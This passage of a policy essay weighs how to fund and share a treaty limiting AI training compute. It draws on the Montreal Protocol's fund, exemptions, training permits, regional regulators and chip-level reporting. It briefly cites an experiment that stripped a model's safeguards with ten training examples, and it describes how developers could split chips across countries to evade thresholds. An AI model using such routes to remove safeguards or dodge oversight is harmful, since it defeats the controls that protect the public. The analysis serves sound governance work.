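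Chip licences and certification can create such payments indirectly, because buyers who don't qualify have to rent from companies that do. Under the American rules of November 2026, a Malaysian company that can't get a licence may have to pay an American cloud company instead. The restrictions don't raise the price for buyers who qualify, and might lower it by reducing demand.

A production limit most resembles a patent. In the example, it raises the price of every new chip by 15,000 dollars without raising the cost of making it. If manufacturers sold a million chips a year at that price, buyers would pay an extra 15 billion dollars, which manufacturers would keep unless governments taxed it away. Owners of existing chips would gain too, because their chips would be worth more.

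A halt to training could also let existing AI suppliers charge more. A country that spends 10 million dollars a year on AI services would pay 2 million dollars more if suppliers raised prices by 20 per cent. That equals the cost of the regulator in the example, but it would not appear in any compliance office's budget. Suppliers would have less protection from competition than a patent gives, because they would still compete with one another and users could keep running models they had already downloaded.

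Defenders of a halt have to justify the payments by the danger that the halt prevents. They can't argue, as defenders of patents can, that the higher prices pay for research, because a halt is meant to stop much of the research. If the danger is large, the payments may be worth making, but that doesn't mean chip makers and AI companies should keep the money.

The Mail & Guardian article notes that some political and technology leaders suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that entrench their dominance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged frontier companies to slow down, which is equally consistent with that suspicion and with real concern about safety. *The Closing Window* expects AI companies to lobby against restraint because they have so much to gain from further development. Companies' statements are therefore weak evidence about who would profit from a limit.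 It is more useful to look at who would receive the extra 15,000 dollars for each chip.

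## Ways to share the costs and the decisions

In the four-state example, a regulator for the university's 64 chips would cost $2 million a year. Other governments could exempt the country from needing one, give it more time, pay for the regulator, help it share one with its neighbours, or offer it models and computing power in return. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combines several of these methods and has run long enough for people to judge how well they work.

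### Exemptions and evasion

An exemption is the cheapest remedy. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, would apply binding rules only to models that took 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP to train and show capabilities well beyond earlier systems. The proposal is based on bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on stricter standards for the banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and left other banks to national rules. Regulators choose which banks face the stricter standards by size and by how hard they think each would be to replace, so Stauffacher pairs compute with demonstrated capability.

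An exemption costs a poor state nothing, but an exempt country may attract developers who want to avoid the rule. Suppose a treaty regulates data centres with more than 1,000 chips. A company could put 900 H100s in each of 20 countries. If it managed to train one model across all the sites, the 18,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about five months. To prevent this, the treaty's threshold would have to apply to each owner's total chips across all countries.

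Evasion of this kind happened under the Montreal Protocol. Developed countries had to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by 1996, but developing countries had until 2010. In the 1990s, smugglers shipped cheap CFCs from countries that still made them to the United States and Europe. The parties kept the later deadline for developing countries and in 1997 agreed that every country must license its CFC imports and exports.

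Article 4 of the Protocol bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and from importing products from them that contain those chemicals, such as refrigerators, unless the non-member shows that it is complying anyway. A CFC producer could therefore gain little by moving to a non-member country. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, but the treaty also offered money, so it's hard to say how much the trade ban contributed. Chip sellers could apply the same rule, and resale licences would cover chips that leave an exempt member.

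Compliance with the ozone treaty is easier to check than compliance with a compute treaty would be, because scientists can measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC were rising eight years after its production should have ended. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The Multilateral Fund, which finances developing countries' compliance with the treaty, has set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional monitoring. KT Press reports in *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) that measured emissions of HFC-23, an industrial by-product, still do not match what governments declare. A hidden training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, so an exemption from compute rules would depend much more on records of chip sales.

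### Who gets more time

Later deadlines apply a principle that diplomats call "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, all states share responsibility for the global environment, but those that did more damage and have more money should do more to repair it. The Paris Agreement on climate change adds each state's "respective capabilities" and national circumstances. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) repeats this formula, but it was a draft for November's climate summit in Antalya, and governments did not adopt it.

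The United States ranks first in both past contribution to AI and present capability. China is harder to place. The Montreal Protocol gave easier terms to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and similar chemicals per person. China qualified, and the parties still class Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as developing countries. A compute treaty that used the Protocol's list of developing countries would give more time to the world's second-largest host of AI compute and to one of the Gulf's largest chip buyers. The number of chips in a country would be a better test of whether it should get more time.

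The Protocol's deadlines come in steps. Most developing countries had to freeze their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that warm the climate, in 2024. They must cut it by 10 per cent by 2029, 30 per cent by 2035, 50 per cent by 2040 and 80 per cent by 2045. India, Pakistan and eight countries in the Middle East have a later schedule that ends in 2047. Under the Trade Facilitation Agreement, each poor country chooses its own dates. The Protocol sets the same steps for every country in a group, so other members can see that a country is falling behind long before the final deadline.

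Steps several years apart were tolerable for refrigerators, which a country replaces over decades, but they are harder to accept for chips, because a country can import enough for a dangerous training run between one step and the next.

### How the Multilateral Fund works

Extra time to comply did not cover the cost of new factories. China and India stayed out of the original Montreal Protocol partly because of its cost, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. The Fund gives its first budget, for 1991 to 1993, as 160 million dollars, while the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) gives 240 million. The figures probably differ because the parties set 160 million and allowed up to 80 million more if other countries joined.

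The fund pays "agreed incremental costs". A cost is incremental if compliance adds it to what a firm or government would have spent anyway. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs new machinery, which would cost $2 million for the old coolant and $2.6 million for a safer one. The incremental cost is $600,000, less anything the factory saves on running costs. The costs are "agreed" because the parties drew up a list of what counts, which includes converting equipment or retiring it early, patents and royalties, training, imported substitutes and recycling.

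Governments keep having to settle new cases. A 2025 document from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, describes firms that had already switched from CFCs to HFCs when the parties decided to restrict HFCs too. The rules let these firms claim funding for a second conversion on the same terms as firms converting for the first time.

Developed countries contribute according to the scale that sets their UN dues, adjusted so that none pays more than 22 per cent. An Executive Committee of seven developing and seven developed countries approves the spending. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose a decision on the other.

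The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports a total of 4.5 billion dollars for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, or about 130 million dollars a year. That is modest for a worldwide industrial conversion. Most projects are small. The Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025) lists 286 approvals that year worth 138.2 million dollars, an average of just under half a million each. The fund also helps pay for the national offices that run the phase-out, a continuing expense that donors often avoid.

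Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press, and the ozone layer is recovering. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund does not account for all of this progress, because rich countries paid for their own conversion and chemical companies found affordable substitutes. No group of developing countries had the same duties without the money, so the fund's effect is hard to isolate. But unlike the International Health Regulations, the Protocol made donors' contributions part of the treaty.

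The amounts still depend on a negotiation every three years. The record budget of 965 million dollars for 2024 to 2026 included only 525.6 million in new contributions, and most of the rest was left over from earlier years. For 2027 to 2029, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the panel's latest estimate of the need was 1.23 to 1.69 billion dollars. In November the parties approved 695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is little more than half of the lowest estimate if it includes leftover money, but a substantial increase over the previous 525.6 million if it counts only new contributions.

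### A similar fund for compute rules

Much of this design would suit a compute treaty. The parties could agree on a list of eligible costs, such as the salaries of a small regulator, a chip register and hosting inspectors. If 60 countries each needed 2 million dollars a year, the fund would spend 120 million a year, slightly less than the amount the Multilateral Fund approved in 2025. That is about 6 dollars a year for each of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

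The scale of contributions would need to change because it would limit the United States to 22 per cent of the bill, although the country hosts 72 per cent of the compute. Countries with few chips would pay much of the rest. A charge per chip would instead collect about 85 million dollars a year from the five American companies that own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute.

The main difference is that a refrigerator maker could buy another coolant, but nobody can sell a substitute for a model that a treaty forbids. A fund could therefore cover administrative and inspection costs but make up for very little of the lost access. The states with the most chips would also have to agree to pay for it, and they have a reason to do so only if they think uninspected chips in poorer countries endanger them.

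### Selling permits to train

A charge on training could raise the money without asking parliaments for it. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph proposes capping the total compute used for high-stakes training runs. Developers would need tradable permits for each run, and regulators would use random audits to catch cheating. A developer whose safeguards did well in independent evaluations would need fewer permits for the same run. Revenue from auctioning permits would help poorer countries build the capacity to audit and evaluate AI.

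Suppose a permit for 10^25 FLOP costs $1 million. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would pay $8 million, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would pay $15 million. The computing for each run would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. Twelve runs of this size at an average multiplier of one would cover the $120 million fund for a year.

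Christoph points to the European Union's carbon market, which issued too many permits at first but later tightened its cap. The emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent since 2005. The comparison is weaker for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so one factory's cut offsets another's excess, but one company's restraint does not offset the danger if another trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Trading can limit the total amount of training, but the riskiest runs would still need a separate rule.

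The multiplier also requires somebody to judge how risky each developer is, which Christoph hopes to avoid by counting compute. Developers would have millions of dollars at stake in that judgment. Poorer countries would benefit only if the treaty earmarked the revenue for them, because otherwise the governments that ran the auctions could keep it.

### Regional regulators and self-reporting chips

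Countries with few chips could also share a regulator. Gomes suggests regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. These authorities would check compliance, settle disputes and adapt standards to local conditions. Smaller countries would pool their specialists in consortia like the regional registries that allocate internet addresses. If ten countries equally split the cost of a 2 million dollar regulator, each would pay 200,000 dollars. Each would still have to pass its own law.

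If a shared regulator stops working, all its members are affected. Lawsuits left AFRINIC, the internet registry for Africa, without a working board for about three years until 2025. A compute regulator in the same position could hold up chip purchases across a continent, so members would need a temporary substitute, perhaps a neighbouring region's regulator.

Gomes wants much of the checking built into the chips. New chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a threshold and report to an authority at intervals. A chip that missed a report would lose some functions but keep working. Old chips would stay in service without these controls, much as the Montreal Protocol let people keep their refrigerators while manufacturers changed the new ones. The aim is to let poorer countries continue downloading and adapting open models while keeping large training runs detectable.

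This approach has two problems. Gomes would tie the most capable models to approved machines to prevent unauthorised copies, so these models would no longer be fully open. The records would also omit some of the most dangerous changes, because these can take too little training to meet any practical threshold for recording. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

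The controls could also create new payments to foreign companies. Gomes would allow patents on the controls for a limited period, as TRIPS does for medicines, provided any manufacturer could build to the same open standard. The Montreal Protocol's list of eligible costs includes patents and royalties, so a compute fund could cover them too.

### Access in return for compliance

Stauffacher doubts that most countries will accept binding rules on extreme risks unless they also get access to AI. The paper cites the nuclear treaty's exchange of restrictions for peaceful technology as a model, and as a warning, because many developing countries think the promised technology never fully arrived. It suggests three forms of access:

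- help with adapting open models to local languages, laws, farming and health care;
- regional computing centres that several countries pay for and share;
- public money for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus, whose developers published the weights, the data and the training method.

The paper doesn't say how much this would cost or who would pay. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP or more, most poor countries would have no duties to perform, so they would have little to bargain with except their political support. Rich countries would have more reason to pay under a stricter rule that needed every country's cooperation.

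*Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft from the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, discusses financing in more detail. It uses Gavi, the alliance that has bought vaccines for poor countries since 2000, as its model. Gavi combines many countries' orders to get lower prices, and each country pays a larger share as its income grows. Gavi also raises money early by selling bonds that donor governments promise to repay. The draft proposes doing the same for computing power, through regional centres and "compute bonds".

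Some of Gavi's methods would work poorly for chips. Gavi is a large customer for vaccine makers, but Nvidia would have little reason to give a discount to 30 countries that each ordered 1,000 H100s. At 30,000 dollars a chip, they would spend 900 million dollars, and their 30,000 chips would have less than 2 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Bonds are risky too, because the chips could be obsolete before donors had finished paying for them.

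Buildings and electricity add to the cost. The South Centre cites construction costs that start at 5 to 6 million dollars per megawatt in Asia and the Pacific and are 10 to 20 per cent above the world average in Africa. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 30,000 chips need 42 megawatts of capacity, which would cost at least 210 million dollars to build. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a 3-billion-dollar Global Fund for AI to support skills, data and computing in developing countries. The fund could pay for such a purchase, but contributions would be voluntary.

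A guarantee of access is worth more if the supplier cannot withdraw it, so after June's order on Anthropic's models, a ministry would reasonably prefer to have downloaded weights and chips in its own country. But the supplier then can no longer cut off access if the country breaks the rules. As a compromise, the two sides could agree that the country keeps what it already has but receives more chips only if it complies.

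### What developing countries asked for in New York

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, up from five in 2022. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America mainly wanted a part in writing the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said developing countries should not be "mere users" of technology from elsewhere or recipients of standards they had little part in shaping. The prime minister of Belize made a similar point about dependence. President Trump dismissed the risks of AI as a hoax.

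Earlier in the year, the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had also stressed the lack of infrastructure, connections and skills. None of these reported requests concerned a limit on training compute, but they would be relevant to one because a compute treaty would set standards for countries that had no part in building the technology.

The UN has two new bodies for AI, and neither can impose a limit. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses existing research. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February by 117 votes to 2. The panel could report how quickly compute requirements are falling, which the parties to a treaty would need to know, but it has no power to set a threshold. Stauffacher proposes that the panel regularly review a threshold, which would require a wider mandate.

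The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for two days a year. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session, in Geneva in July. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, explain that it is for exchanging views, not negotiating treaties, and that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. They propose using it to prepare a detailed roadmap that governments could then negotiate.

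*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies. Oweke expects no chance to strengthen them before 2027 or 2028, though any member state can propose a resolution to the General Assembly in the meantime. He calls persuading the American government to give the UN a larger role "an extremely uphill task".

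### The case for a smaller group

A few capable states could act sooner. Camelli and de Mooij want the UN to lead, but they concede that the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, can move faster on technical standards. Together, the United States and China could limit most large training runs before a wider conference met.

November's climate summit shows how slow universal talks can be. It ended two days late without its main political text, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung, who write for the campaign group Third World Network, blame the European Union for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. But governments did agree on 36 other items, Hürriyet Daily News reports in *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

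Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and most others joined later, after the parties had added the fund. This supports starting a compute agreement with the states that matter most. It also suggests that the founders may have to change the terms to bring in the rest, so they would do well to allow for such changes in the original text.

How strong a claim other countries have to a vote depends on what the group decides. If the United States and China limit only their own developers, they need nobody's permission, though countries that rent their models will be affected. If they bar Tanzania's exports or require it to search for chips, Tanzania has a much stronger claim to a say. Developing countries already object to the European Union's border charge on carbon-intensive imports because the EU imposed it on its own. The Montreal Protocol's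 trade ban was easier to defend because any country could join the treaty and get funding for compliance.

Some international funds share decisions as well as money. The new board of the Adaptation Fund, which helps poor countries cope with climate change, will have 17 members, most of them from developing countries. The states that own the chips would be very unlikely to accept a minority of seats on a body that limited their training runs. The Multilateral Fund's rule, which requires a majority within each group, would be easier for them to accept because neither group could outvote the other.

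A treaty with the same rule can still change quickly. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up cuts in a chemical they already control with two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. The change binds every party about six months later, without new ratifications. A compute treaty could lower its threshold in the same way. If compute requirements fell threefold a year, they would drop by a factor of about 1.7 during those six months, so the parties would have to set the new threshold low enough to allow for the delay.
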